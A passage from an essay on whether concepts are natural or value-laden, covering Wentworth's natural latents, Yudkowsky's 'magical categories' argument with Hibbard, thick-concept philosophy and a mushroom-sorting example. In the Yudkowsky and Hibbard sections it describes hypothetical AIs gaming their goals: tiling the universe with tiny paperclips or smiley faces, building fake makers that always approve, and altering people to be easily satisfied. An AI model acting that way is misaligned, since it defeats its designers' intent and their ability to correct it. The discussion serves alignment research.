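The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has tried to explain why the world should contain such useful groupings and why very different minds should find the same ones. He developed his "natural abstraction hypothesis" as part of a plan for understanding agency, which he discussed in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). The most detailed summary and critique, *Natural Abstractions* by Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), divides the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that many cognitive systems, including people and machine-learning models, learn similar abstractions. The second is that these abstractions consist of information that can be recovered from many different parts of a system.

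A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is heading. It doesn't need to track how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise soon drowns out any effect the mouse could predict. An animal that wanted to play with the cat would also need to know the cat's position and direction.

Wentworth's explanation relies on general facts about physics. Things mostly affect their neighbours, so information has to pass through many stages to reach anything far away. Noise destroys some of it at each stage, and in chaotic systems small unknown differences quickly grow large. Most details of an object therefore make no predictable difference at a distance, and a short summary can capture the few that do. In a spinning gear, for example, we can work out the speed of rotation from any small patch of metal, but we can't work out the velocity of one particular atom from a distant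 patch.

His "telephone theorem", named after the game of whispering a message down a line, makes part of this precise. In a chain of variables where each depends only on the one before, the information that later variables contain about the first can never increase. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off. In the long run, whatever information survives is passed on without loss.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, mention some evidence that minds do converge. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, which is far too few to choose between all the possible meanings, so they must have narrowed down the candidates before they hear the word. This is good evidence that people share a strong inductive bias. It is weaker evidence about minds in general, because babies also share a kind of brain and a set of needs. (Wentworth and Lorell also cite similarities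 between trained neural networks, which researchers can test more directly.)

### Natural latents and a biased coin

Wentworth and Lorell replace the general idea of an abstraction with an exact definition. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that is not itself one of them, such as the temperature that explains how the molecules in a gas are moving. For two observations, X₁ and X₂, a latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

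The first is mediation. Once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The second is redundancy. We can work out Λ from either observation alone, using some function f₁ of X₁ or f₂ of X₂:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. Measuring any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk by studying those in a distant chunk.

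Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol has a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. X₁ is the first batch of flips and X₂ is the second.

The bias meets the mediation condition exactly, since anyone who knew it would learn nothing about the second batch from the first. The median nearly meets the redundancy condition, because both batches usually have the same median. The medians are likely to differ only if the coin is almost fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt if the bias is within 0.03 of one half, as it is for about 6% of coins. For those coins the uncertainty is about one bit, the same as for the toss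 of a fair coin, so the average over all coins is roughly 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058.

Their first theorem says that any latent that meets the mediation condition determines any latent that meets the redundancy condition. The two batches are related only through the bias, so if we can work out the median from either batch alone, we can also work it out from the bias. When a condition holds only approximately, the theorem limits the error. In this example, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

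The median is not a natural latent because it leaves too much out. If Carol knows only that heads came up more often, learning that the first batch had 900 heads should still change what she expects from the second. By contrast, in a similar example with 1,000 rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell treat the bias as an approximate natural latent between the first 500 rolls and the last 500. It can only be approximate because no finite number of rolls reveals a bias exactly.

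Many useful regularities have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity has the same value in both observations and accounts for everything that connects them. The heights of fathers and sons are correlated, but no informative quantity can be calculated reliably from the father's height alone and also from the son's. The number three raises a different problem, because nobody could tell from the rug alone that a rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor make three things.

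### What the theorem guarantees about translation

Their main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who have different internal models of the same environment. It makes three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂.
- Each agent's latent variables account for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so both meet the mediation condition.
- They agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂.

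Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. Her latent is a function of Bob's if anyone who knew the value of his could calculate the value of hers.

One half of the proof follows from the first theorem. Alice's latent meets the redundancy condition and Bob's meets the mediation condition, so his determines hers. For the other half, Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob could use a very crude latent, such as a complete record of X₁. This meets the mediation condition, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ from being told X₁ again. Bob could equally use a complete record of X₂. To guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers in both cases, Alice needs a latent that can be calculated from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

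In Carol's case, Alice might think in terms of the coin's bias while Bob remembers every flip in the first batch. Bob has no concept of bias, but his memory contains enough information to estimate it closely. The guarantee doesn't apply in reverse, since Alice can't recover Bob's list of flips from the bias. If both use natural latents, each can calculate the other's.

This matters for Friendly AI because if a human concept is a natural latent, a machine that meets the three assumptions has the information needed to reconstruct it, even if the machine models the world very differently from people and nobody trained it to use that concept.

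But the theorem applies only to agents who make the same predictions. Someone who believes that all emeralds are grue expects blue ones after 2050 and his neighbours don't, so it doesn't apply to them. Wentworth and Lorell start with agents who have already learned to make the same predictions, whereas Goodman asked how agents could learn to do that.

### Objections from Chan, Lang and Jenner

Some of Chan, Lang and Jenner's critique, which predates the 2025 theorem, no longer applies. They objected that Wentworth's results concerned infinite limits and that many of his proofs were only sketches. Wentworth accepted the point about limits, and the 2025 paper gives full proofs with error bounds for finite systems. He also admitted that he had been too confident in calling it basically proven that short summaries capture what matters far away, after they objected that the theorems didn't address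 how long the summaries would be.

Several of their other objections still apply. One is that information theory ignores how hard it is to use information. Cryptographers believe that some scrambling functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled version of a message contains all the information in the original, but nobody can read it. Similarly, a machine's internal variables might determine a human concept without anyone being able to extract it. Wentworth agreed that this was a gap. This gap also brings back the grue problem. Anyone who knows when an object was first examined can translate between "green" and "grue" without losing information, so the theory gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

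Another objection is that how much information the parts of a system share depends on how we divide it up. Imagine two particles that are always both near +1 or both near −1. If we describe them by their positions, they share some information, since we can infer roughly where one is from where the other is. If we describe the same particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, the shared information disappears. The centre of mass is near +1 or −1, the distance is always close to zero, and we can't infer anything about one from the other.

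Wentworth replied that the universe has a preferred division because causes act locally, and that an agent's senses don't normally mix signals from places far apart. This seems right for many everyday objects. But physicists often describe a large group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from that point, which is a sensible description even though it mixes information from the whole group. The 2025 theorem doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on a division.

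A further objection matters more for the question of values. Wentworth expects natural abstractions to be roughly discrete. A mind may or may not have the concept of a tree, but he thinks there is no natural concept that is only slightly different from "tree". He accepts that values affect selection, which is the choice of concepts an agent uses. An alien who watched the Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of trees. But Wentworth denies that values affect boundaries, because he thinks they don't influence which concepts are available.

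He replies similarly to the example of land ownership and aircraft. He thinks people have natural concepts but define them badly. On this reading, lawmakers who let aircraft fly over private land were correcting a poor definition of ownership, not changing the concept. That is possible, but it is hard to see what fact about ownership before aircraft could have settled how high above the land it extended.

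Chan, Lang and Jenner found no theorem showing that abstractions are discrete. A gear's rotation speed and temperature can both be recovered from many parts of the gear, but so can any weighted sum of the two, and Wentworth treated all the recoverable information as a single block in his mathematics. Choosing 100 colours for storing a picture of a dog raises the same doubt, because the best choice changes slightly with the measure of error, or if the dog turns its head. Wentworth answers that small variations are harmless as long as the main clusters stay the same. If a scatter plot has six clear clumps, different methods may find six groups or merge them into two or three, but they won't find a continuous range of groupings in between.

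But not everything forms clumps. Buckner, in *Transitional Gradation in the Mind*, gives the textbook example of gulls around the Arctic Circle. Each population can breed with its neighbours, but the two at the ends of the chain look different and can't breed with each other. Any line between species along the chain would be arbitrary. Buckner also cites large studies that found no gap between ordinary unhappiness and depressive disorders. Doctors still have to decide whom to treat, and they can't determine the cutoff from the facts about mood.

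There is also some doubt about what would count as evidence against the hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a later critique, challenges the claim that a wide variety of minds should converge on the same concepts. If two minds don't share a concept, a defender can say the claim was only about most minds. Wentworth has suggested that the claim covers distributed systems produced by local selection pressures. That would make it easier to test, but people would still argue about which systems qualify.

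### Shareable concepts and useful ones

Even if all of these problems were solved, the theorem would show which concepts two agents can translate, but not which ones an agent with a particular goal will use. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an intuitive argument on that point. They expect a system that has to make predictions through a narrow channel to represent natural latents often, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that preserves all the information one observation gives about another. Chan, Lang and Jenner had asked for a theorem showing that training or evolution produces minds that use these abstractions, and the 2025 paper doesn't provide one.

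Carol's coin illustrates the difficulty. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time. This bias is the best summary of what the two batches have in common, but it is nearly useless to a gambler who has bet on the 317th flip, since it leaves him with 0.97 bits of uncertainty out of a possible 1. Someone who has bet on which side will come up more often in the next thousand flips only needs to know whether the bias is above one half. These people can agree on every probability and still need different summaries.

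A casino might call a coin "unfair" if it lands heads less than 48% or more than 52% of the time. Each coin's bias is a fact that doesn't depend on the casino's goals. But if every bias is equally common, there is no gap at 48% or 52%, so the casino has to choose those cutoffs based on its goals, by weighing the cost of replacing coins against the cost of losing bets.

Human values might be natural abstractions. Chan, Lang and Jenner call this possibility especially fortunate, because even crude methods of aligning an AI might then work. Even if human values aren't natural abstractions, researchers would find machines easier to understand if they shared many of our other concepts. But no one has shown that "harm", for example, meets the two conditions for a natural latent. A surgeon's incision and an attacker's cut can do similar damage to the skin, so a summary of the physical damage wouldn't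 distinguish them.

A summary of human behaviour might include the concept of harm. People punish attackers and thank surgeons, and they record their reasons in laws, novels and hospital complaints, so information about what they count as harm is widely available. An agent trying to predict what people will do would have a reason to learn the concept, even if it didn't care whether anyone was harmed. Its designers would still have to make its goals refer to that concept, a difficulty alignment researchers call the pointers problem.

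## The view that only some concepts depend on values, and Friendly AI needs those

Yudkowsky holds a third view, which combines parts of the other two. He thinks the world largely determines where a concept's boundary should go if an agent needs the concept only for prediction. But the boundaries of some concepts depend on what a person cares about, and these are the concepts a Friendly AI would most need, such as "person" and "happiness". In 2008 he called them unnatural categories, and they were later called value-laden concepts.

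### Two poisons

Yudkowsky starts with the general concept of poison. Nobody could sort hemlock and cyanide from carrots and water just by looking at them, because the relevant difference is in what they do to the person who swallows them. As a rough definition, a substance is a fatal poison for someone if giving it to her would cause her to die. This needs qualifying, since a ton of carrots dropped on her head would also kill her. Fatal poisons may have little in common chemically, but as long as everyone agrees on who is dead, an experiment can determine whether a substance is one.

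Yudkowsky then imagines two poisons. One makes a kidney wither. The other destroys most of the brain but leaves enough for the body to keep breathing, provided a hospital feeds it. People would call the first poison dangerous and the second fatal. Both destroy an organ and leave a breathing body, and he argues that induction doesn't require anyone to distinguish between them. People do so because they care far more about a brain than about a kidney, and they want a word that will help them choose the first poison if they ever have to choose.

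Someone interested only in prediction would still have good reasons to tell the two victims apart, because the first may be back at work within months and the second will never speak again. But prediction doesn't provide a reason to class the second victim with the dead. She is like a corpse in what she will say and do, but like many other patients in her temperature, her pulse and her response to an infection. Davis said something similar about dolphins, but a sailor and a biologist can each keep their own grouping. A hospital has to decide whether this patient is dead, and therefore which similarities matter.

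The dispute over Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose husband and parents disagreed about ending her life support, publicly raised the question of what makes someone a person. Yudkowsky considers two quick answers: that she was a person because she had human DNA, and that she wasn't because her cerebral cortex had wasted away. A DNA test can confirm the first fact and a brain scan the second, but neither can show which fact decides whether someone is a person. He thinks people can use moral argument to redraw such a boundary, and that doing so clarifies what they value and thereby changes it. He doesn't infer that all answers are equally good.

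"True happiness" is a more extreme case. If electrodes permanently stimulate the pleasure centre of someone's brain, his state may closely resemble happiness. Whether people call it true happiness depends mostly on whether they think that kind of pleasure is worth having. Yudkowsky expects the same to be true, sooner or later, of most things that people value for their own sake.

### When a paperclip becomes a final goal

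Whether a concept is value-laden can also depend on how an agent uses it. For most people, "paperclip" is a fairly natural category. They want paperclips to hold papers together, so if they find a strange object that might be one, they can try it on a few sheets.

Yudkowsky imagines someone who values paperclips for their own sake and wants the universe to contain as many as possible. She trains an AI on examples of paperclips and near misses such as staples and gluesticks. The AI sorts new objects exactly as she would, so she makes maximising the number of paperclips its final goal. Once it is powerful, it considers molecule-sized objects shaped like paperclips. If she had thought of these, she would have agonised over them and eventually decided that they weren't real paperclips, but the AI fills the universe with them. It could not have discovered her decision by experimenting on the objects.

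The everyday test would have excluded these objects because they are too small to hold papers together. But she doesn't want paperclips for holding papers, so the test no longer determines which objects she wants.

The example also shows a difference between using a concept to predict and using it as a goal. Two office workers may have slightly different concepts of a paperclip and never find out, because everything in their office clearly is one or clearly isn't. An agent with a goal makes new things, and it has a reason to make whatever fits its concept and takes the fewest resources. It may therefore produce huge numbers of objects on which its concept and its maker's differ. Wentworth's argument that small variations in a concept are harmless as long as the main clusters stay the same is much more convincing for prediction than for goals.

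Yudkowsky hints that the problem remains if the AI asks its maker what counts as a paperclip and treats her "yes" as decisive. He points back to the words "ask", "me" and "say 'Yes'". If the AI's goal is to hear its maker say yes, the boundaries of "maker" and "say" matter just as the boundary of "paperclip" did. The AI might then achieve its goal by building something that fits its concept of "maker" and always agrees.

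### Hibbard's proposal and the count of possible concepts

Yudkowsky developed the argument in a long dispute with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected the idea of controlling machines with laws like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, because laws are ambiguous and he worried that a super-intelligent machine would look for loopholes. He wanted machines to have love for all humans as their basic emotion. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines, which would be rewarded for human happiness and penalised for unhappiness. Hibbard recognised some dangers, such as the possibility that a machine rewarded for average happiness might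 benefit from the deaths of unhappy people.

In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would cover the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces. He had raised a similar objection in a 2003 email exchange with Hibbard, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, where the machine makes quintillions of tiny mannequins.

In *Magical Categories*, the fullest version of his argument, he counts possible concepts as he did for the tennis problem. A 256-by-256-pixel image has 65,536 pixels, each either black or white, so there are 2^65536 possible images, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. A concept either includes or excludes each image, so there are 2^(2^65536) possible concepts. A learner with no inductive bias would need a label for every possible image to be sure which concept its trainer had in mind.

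Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story that he could never trace to a source and that may not be true. Army researchers had 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it then classified the other half perfectly. But the network did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Testing it on the other half of their photographs didn't reveal the mistake, because those had the same flaw.

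Every learner needs an inductive bias because there are so many possible concepts, but that doesn't show that smiles are harder to learn than horses. The number of ways to classify images is the same for both, and people learn what a horse is from a few examples. The smile differs because the trainer's reason for rejecting a microscopic smiley face has little to do with how the face looks. Yudkowsky points out that someone sorting works of art might readily say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though she is only paint. Hibbard would reject the tiny faces because they aren't what he wants a powerful machine to make. His labels for photographs of people and cats reflect his values only to the extent that the photographs include cases where those values affect the label.

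According to Yudkowsky, people overlook this dependence on values for two reasons. They underestimate how complicated their own concepts are, because they draw their boundaries without noticing the moral reasoning involved. They also find it hard to believe that an intelligent machine would choose an option that looks absurd to them. He calls the resulting mistake the fallacy of magical categories, in which a designer expects a simple word to specify everything the AI is supposed to do.

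### What Hibbard's reply gets right

Hibbard (2006) answered in the email *Re: Two draft papers* that people able to build a super-intelligence could also build a recogniser of human expressions that was better than any human. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

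Yudkowsky (2006) responded in the same email thread by distinguishing between telling things apart and classifying them. Any competent system can tell a smiley face from a human face, he wrote, just as it can tell two photographs of one person apart. The question is whether it puts the two faces in the same category. If the researchers in the tank story had wanted a weather detector, they could have used the same photographs and labels, and they would have thought the network stupid for learning about tanks instead. In an earlier reply, Yudkowsky argued that people measure an AI's stupidity by how far its behaviour is from what they wanted. A network the size of a galaxy could make the same "mistake".

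This answers the charge of contradiction, but Hibbard (2006) made a better argument in his last email of the exchange. He pointed out that people mostly agree about how to classify things, and that they depend on this agreement to understand one another. A sufficiently intelligent machine could learn to classify as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. People overwhelmingly agree that a microscopic smiley face isn't human, so the machine would learn this too. Hibbard accepted that people disagree about some cases, and claimed only that the AI would follow the consensus where one exists.

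He was right that a machine can learn about a concept by studying people even if the concept depends on human values, as harm does. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models have already done so. Yudkowsky's examples are most persuasive against a machine that learns a concept from a small set of pictures and never learns more about it.

By the time of this exchange, Hibbard had explicitly rejected that design, with its hard-wired recognition, in favour of a plan he had published in 2004. In the 2004 plan, one process would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when the people it currently recognised agreed with it. Another would learn how to act, with human happiness as its reward. Yudkowsky saw no important difference between the two designs. He thought a powerful AI of this kind might mass-produce things that fit its concept of a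 programmer, all of them saying that hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make, are happy.

Hibbard's new plan does differ from a frozen classifier, because it would have corrected many of the errors that such a classifier makes. But his argument depends on the machine being rewarded for agreement with people, and to build it, someone has to specify which beings count as people and which of their responses count as agreement. A machine with a good understanding of human opinion would know that the tiny programmers weren't people in the ordinary sense, but that knowledge would affect its actions only if its reward depended on the ordinary sense.

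Even if the machine learns the right concept, its designers may have chosen the wrong goal. Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose concept of a smile matches Hibbard's for every human face. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it is powerful enough, it can wire their faces into permanent smiles.

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that his proposal had a flaw, though not the one Yudkowsky had described. The AI would learn to recognise people's long-term satisfaction with their lives, and would then get more reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. Hibbard thought this made the argument about smiley faces moot. But whether someone is satisfied with her life after a machine has altered her to be satisfied with anything is itself a value-laden question. Some people would say she is, and others would say this isn't what they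 meant by satisfaction.

### Why "important side effect" takes a long message

Yudkowsky's examples all involve gaps in what the AI has seen. Later entries in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explain why even an AI with excellent factual knowledge might draw the wrong boundary. They draw on David Hume's distinction between what is and what ought to be, which implies that facts about the world don't determine what an agent should want. According to Arbital's *Humean degree of freedom*, a mind has such a degree of freedom wherever a concept or label depends on its choice of utility function. For example, the concept "important" depends on values because an effect is important to someone if it changes something she cares about.

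According to *value laden*, an AI that can predict human biology well will have simple terms for things like the thyroid and serotonin, but it may still take a long message in those terms to describe which changes are important. If its model of a patient contains 1,000 variables, a designer might have to give it 1,000 yes-or-no answers to specify which ones matter. She would also have to explain how big a change has to be and in what circumstances it matters. "Any change at all" takes only a few words, however many variables there are. This is one reason why some researchers would rather have an AI limit all of its effects than only the bad ones.

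People don't notice how long a full description of "bad side effect" would be because they fill in the details from their own values. The short phrase is enough when the listener already cares about roughly the same things as the speaker.

The length of the message does depend on how much order there is in what people care about. In the cancer example, the designer might tell the AI that a side effect is important if the patient would notice it. This short rule handles the two chemicals, since the patient would notice the change in her mood but not a 5% rise in thyroid-stimulating hormone. But it also counts a day of hiccups as important and leaves out a painless change that takes ten years off her life. Each exception the designer adds makes the message longer, and she can't be sure she has thought of them all.

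A more promising message would refer to the patient's own judgement, for example "whatever she would object to if she understood it". A good model of human biology and behaviour could help the AI work out much of what that includes, which supports Hibbard's idea that an AI can learn from what people agree on. But the treatment may change the patient's mood, and her mood may change what she objects to. The designer has to decide whether the patient's opinion before or after the treatment counts, and biological facts don't settle that. The complete message may be much shorter than a list of 1,000 variables, but it still contains a decision about values.

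Even technical words can hide such decisions. Suppose engineers want an adequate computer simulation of a human brain. The simulation can't match the brain's behaviour exactly, because a brain is almost certainly a chaotic system. The engineers would accept some differences, but not epilepsy or psychopathy. By "adequate", they mean that using the simulation would be nearly as good as using the brain, so they need to know which differences would make the simulation worse.

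### New cases bring new considerations

The same entry uses the example of a preserved brain to show that learning the verdicts on past cases may not be enough. Programmers teach an AI their concept of a person. They tell it that rocks and shoes aren't people, that cats aren't people although people value them, and that Alice, Bob and Carol are people. The AI should ask about chimpanzees, dolphins and itself. Nobody thinks to mention a brain preserved at a very low temperature in the hope of reviving its owner later.

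The frozen brain is cold, still and unresponsive, so in many physical respects it is more like a rock than like Alice. The simplest concept of a person that fits the examples will probably exclude it. Yet someone who wants to avoid harming people would have a reason to protect it, because its owner might live again. The possibility of revival made no difference to the earlier verdicts, since Alice was obviously a person without it and the rock could never be revived. So the AI could have learned all of those verdicts perfectly without learning that the possibility of revival matters.

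Yudkowsky makes the same point about Schiavo, who was still breathing with much of her brain destroyed. No set of examples of living and dead people from ancient Greece could have taught an AI what to do about her, because nobody there was on life support and the people labelling the examples would have had no reason to consider such a case.

Better examples would help with the frozen brain. If the programmers had included people who were asleep, under anaesthetic or in a temporary coma, the AI might have worked out that unresponsive people still count as persons if they can recover. More varied training data therefore leaves less out. But the programmers would have to know that recovery matters, or include cases in which it does by luck.

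Some people would think it wrong to destroy a frozen brain, and others would consider it a dead body part that nobody will ever revive. Even an AI that predicted their present opinions perfectly would find only this disagreement, and people may need new moral arguments to draw a boundary. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), Yudkowsky called the problem of Friendly AI solvable but not simple, and recommended that an AI learn human values in detail as a starting point for further reflection.

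### Whether cruelty has a pattern an outsider could see

Philosophers were discussing a similar problem about thick concepts, such as "cruel", long before anyone proposed a Friendly AI. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* attributes to Charles Stevenson and Richard Hare the idea that such concepts have two separate parts. On this analysis, someone who calls an act cruel is saying that it has certain descriptive features and also expressing disapproval of it. If so, someone could learn which acts are cruel from the features alone.

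John McDowell challenged this in 1981, in a passage Väyrynen quotes in *Shapelessness in Context*. McDowell accepted that two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some other way, but argued that cruel acts might still have nothing else in common. However many of them we listed in purely factual terms, we might not be able to see in those terms why they belong together. Someone who didn't understand the concept would then be unable to extend the list to new cases. Philosophers call this the shapelessness thesis, because it implies that evaluative concepts have no shape visible from outside the evaluative outlook.

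In an example Väyrynen quotes from Margaret Little, kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel. A spinal tap hurts but isn't cruel. It is hard to say what distinguishes the first three without using the concept of cruelty. Simon Kirchin adds that the relevant details can keep changing. Refusing to share chocolate with a small child who badly wants some may be cruel, but it can be kind if the refusal is meant to protect her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing the chocolate may be kinder after all.

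Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, considers an outsider who tries to copy how a community applies an evaluative concept without engaging with its values. She thinks it implausible that he could succeed, and one explanation is that there is no factual pattern for him to find. An AI that understood biology and physics but had never considered what people care about would be in much the same position.

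Yudkowsky holds that a purely factual description of a value-laden concept would be very long. McDowell goes further and suggests that there may be no such description. Väyrynen points out that a pattern too complicated for people to put into words would still be a pattern, so the difficulty of describing cruelty doesn't prove that it is shapeless.

He also distinguishes a weak version of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak version, the meaning of "cruel" doesn't include a factual pattern, just as the meaning of "water" long left out H2O, but cruel acts might share one anyway. In the strong version, cruel acts share no such pattern. Väyrynen found no direct argument for the strong version in the literature. The boldest conclusion he saw anyone explicitly defend was that the strong version might be true for all we know.

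His main objection is that values may have nothing to do with the problem. It is also hard to say what all painful experiences have in common without using the word "painful", which he doesn't consider an evaluative term. Biologists classify some body structures by their role in development, which can stay the same even when the underlying genes and molecules change. Even "horse" and "red" are notoriously hard to define in other terms. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, give the example of tin openers, which are physical objects but don't form a category in physics.

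This objection weakens the argument based on "cruel", because the lack of a definition doesn't show that a concept depends on values. It doesn't affect the example of the two poisons, where Yudkowsky identifies the values that explain the boundary. It also gives some reason for optimism about machines, because a concept that resists definition may still be learnable from examples. Image classifiers can learn to recognise horses, although nobody can give them a satisfactory definition of a horse.

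### The argument from finite learning

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against shapelessness from the fact that people learn moral concepts. In their example, someone hears that an action broke a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and decides that it was right. When she finds out that many more people died as a result, she judges it wrong again. Her judgement reverses as often as in the chocolate case, but a factual discovery explains each reversal.

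Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out the reasoning. People have finite minds and learn a concept from a finite number of cases, yet they can apply it to cases they have never seen. The best explanation is that the cases have something in common that people have picked up on. If right actions had nothing in common except being right, it would be a mystery how anyone learned to recognise a new one.

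The common feature doesn't have to be simple. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that games share no single feature and are linked only by overlapping similarities, like members of a family. Suppose there are just four games. The first and second share feature F₁, the second and third share F₂, and the third and fourth share F₃. No single feature belongs to all four, but each has F₁, F₂ or F₃. Jackson, Pettit and Smith count this as a pattern.

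Anyone can create a pattern of this kind by listing the members of a group, since each of the four games is the first, second, third or fourth. Such a list wouldn't help with a fifth game, so Tsu takes the three philosophers to mean a list of features that also covers new cases. He doubts that such a list exists, and cites an objection from Jay Garfield. If the pattern is extremely complicated, it isn't clear how people with limited minds could learn it. If it is simple enough to learn, someone should have been able to state it by now, but nobody has, even for games.

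Garfield's objection seems too strong, because people often learn patterns they can't state. Most of us recognise a friend's face immediately but would struggle to describe it well enough for a stranger to pick her out. Speakers also follow grammatical rules that linguists find hard to write down. The argument from finite learning therefore gives a good reason to think there is some pattern in how people use moral concepts, even if nobody can put it into words.

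Intelligent learners might not all learn the same concept from the same cases. A child learning what "cruel" means already dislikes pain and knows how it feels to be left out. When she hears that kicking the dog and not inviting a classmate were both cruel, she has some idea of what to look for. Her feelings are part of her inductive bias. A machine without such feelings might settle on a different concept that fits the same examples equally well. To learn the child's concept, it would need many more examples or a detailed model of people's reactions.

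This makes Jackson, Pettit and Smith's conclusion compatible with Yudkowsky's. There can be a factual pattern in what people call cruel, and conveying it to a mind that doesn't share their concerns can still take a long message.

The argument also covers only the cases that people know how to classify. Jackson, Pettit and Smith allow that someone who has mastered a concept may find it indeterminate whether a new case falls under it. This rarely matters when the question is whether an unusual pastime is a game. But an AI in charge of a frozen brain has to either keep it cold or let it thaw, even if it is indeterminate whether the brain falls under the relevant concept.

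## Whether limited capacity forces a choice that only goals can make

James and Wentworth would both accept that a limited agent has to ignore some differences between things, but they would disagree about how much its goals determine which ones. A small example helps to separate the influence of goals from that of the world.

### Four kinds of mushroom and two baskets

A forager finds four equally common kinds of mushroom: red and safe, red and toxic, brown and safe, and brown and toxic. She can test them in the forest, so she knows which kind each one is when she picks it. But she has only two baskets, and at home she can remember only which basket a mushroom came from. An artificial agent with one bit of memory for each mushroom would be in the same position.

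Suppose she wants to eat the mushrooms. Eating a safe one is worth +1 to her, eating a toxic one is worth −10, and leaving one uneaten is worth 0. If she sorts by toxicity, she can eat everything in the safe basket. Half of the mushrooms are safe, so she averages 0.5 per mushroom. If she sorts by colour, half of each basket is toxic. Eating from either would average (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5 per mushroom, so she eats nothing and gets 0.

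For a dyer, using a red mushroom is worth +1, using a brown one is worth -1 because it spoils the dye, and leaving one unused is worth 0. He averages 0.5 per mushroom if he sorts by colour and 0 if he sorts by toxicity, the reverse of the eater's result.

As with the two hints about a number from 1 to 8, counting information doesn't help to choose between the two sortings. Each gives exactly 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify a mushroom's kind. Any other sorting into equal halves does too, even one that groups the red safe mushrooms with the brown toxic ones and is useless to both people.

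Structure in the world can break the tie. Suppose that red mushrooms also have spots, a thick stem, a ring and white spores, and grow under birch trees, while brown ones have none of these features. Six of the seven features now always go together. To see how well a sorting accounts for this pattern, we can add up the uncertainty about each feature within each group and subtract the uncertainty about all seven together. The difference is the dependence that remains among the features after sorting.

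Before any sorting, the dependence among the features is 7 − 2 = 5 bits. In a basket sorted by colour, only toxicity is uncertain, so the remaining dependence is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. In a basket sorted by toxicity, the other six features are uncertain by 1 bit each, but a single bit would settle all six, so the remaining dependence is still 6 − 1 = 5 bits, and sorting by toxicity accounts for none of the pattern.

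Anyone who wanted a good general-purpose concept would therefore sort by colour, which is also a natural latent for the six correlated features. But the eater would still gain nothing from sorting by colour.

The example is extreme because toxicity is unrelated to anything else. In a real forest, related mushrooms often contain the same poisons, so a botanist's categories help people who want to eat them. If 95% of brown mushrooms were safe, the eater could sort by colour, eat the brown ones and gain an average of 0.225 per mushroom. If only 90% were safe, she would do better to eat nothing. A natural grouping's usefulness to her depends on how closely it matches what she cares about and how harmful a mistake would be.

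### The ugly duckling theorem

Satosi Watanabe proved a theorem in the 1960s that makes it harder to defend the view that similarity is simply a fact about things, and that we can therefore group similar things together without appealing to goals. He named it after Hans Christian Andersen's ugly duckling because it seems to imply that a duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

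In the theorem, a predicate is anything that is either true or false of each kind of thing. By the same count as for the tennis days, four kinds of mushroom allow 2^4 = 16 predicates. For any two kinds, 2 × 2 = 4 of these predicates are true of both, because each such predicate can be either true or false of each of the other two kinds. In general, with n kinds, any two share 2^(n−2) of the 2^n predicates.

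The red safe and red toxic mushrooms, for example, share the predicates "red", "red or safe", "red or toxic" and "mushroom". The red safe and brown toxic ones differ in both colour and toxicity, but they also share four predicates, "red or toxic", "brown or safe", "mushroom" and "either red and safe or brown and toxic". In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson measures resemblance, for illustration, by the proportion of properties that two things share. Any two kinds of mushroom share 4 of the 12 predicates that are true of at least one of them, so they resemble each other to degree one third.

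Whether "either red and safe or brown and toxic" seems contrived depends, as with "grue", on which words a speaker starts with. If a language had the single word "matched" for these mushrooms, speakers who started with "red" and "matched" would have to define "safe" as "either red and matched or brown and unmatched". In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) proved a general theorem that covers both cases.

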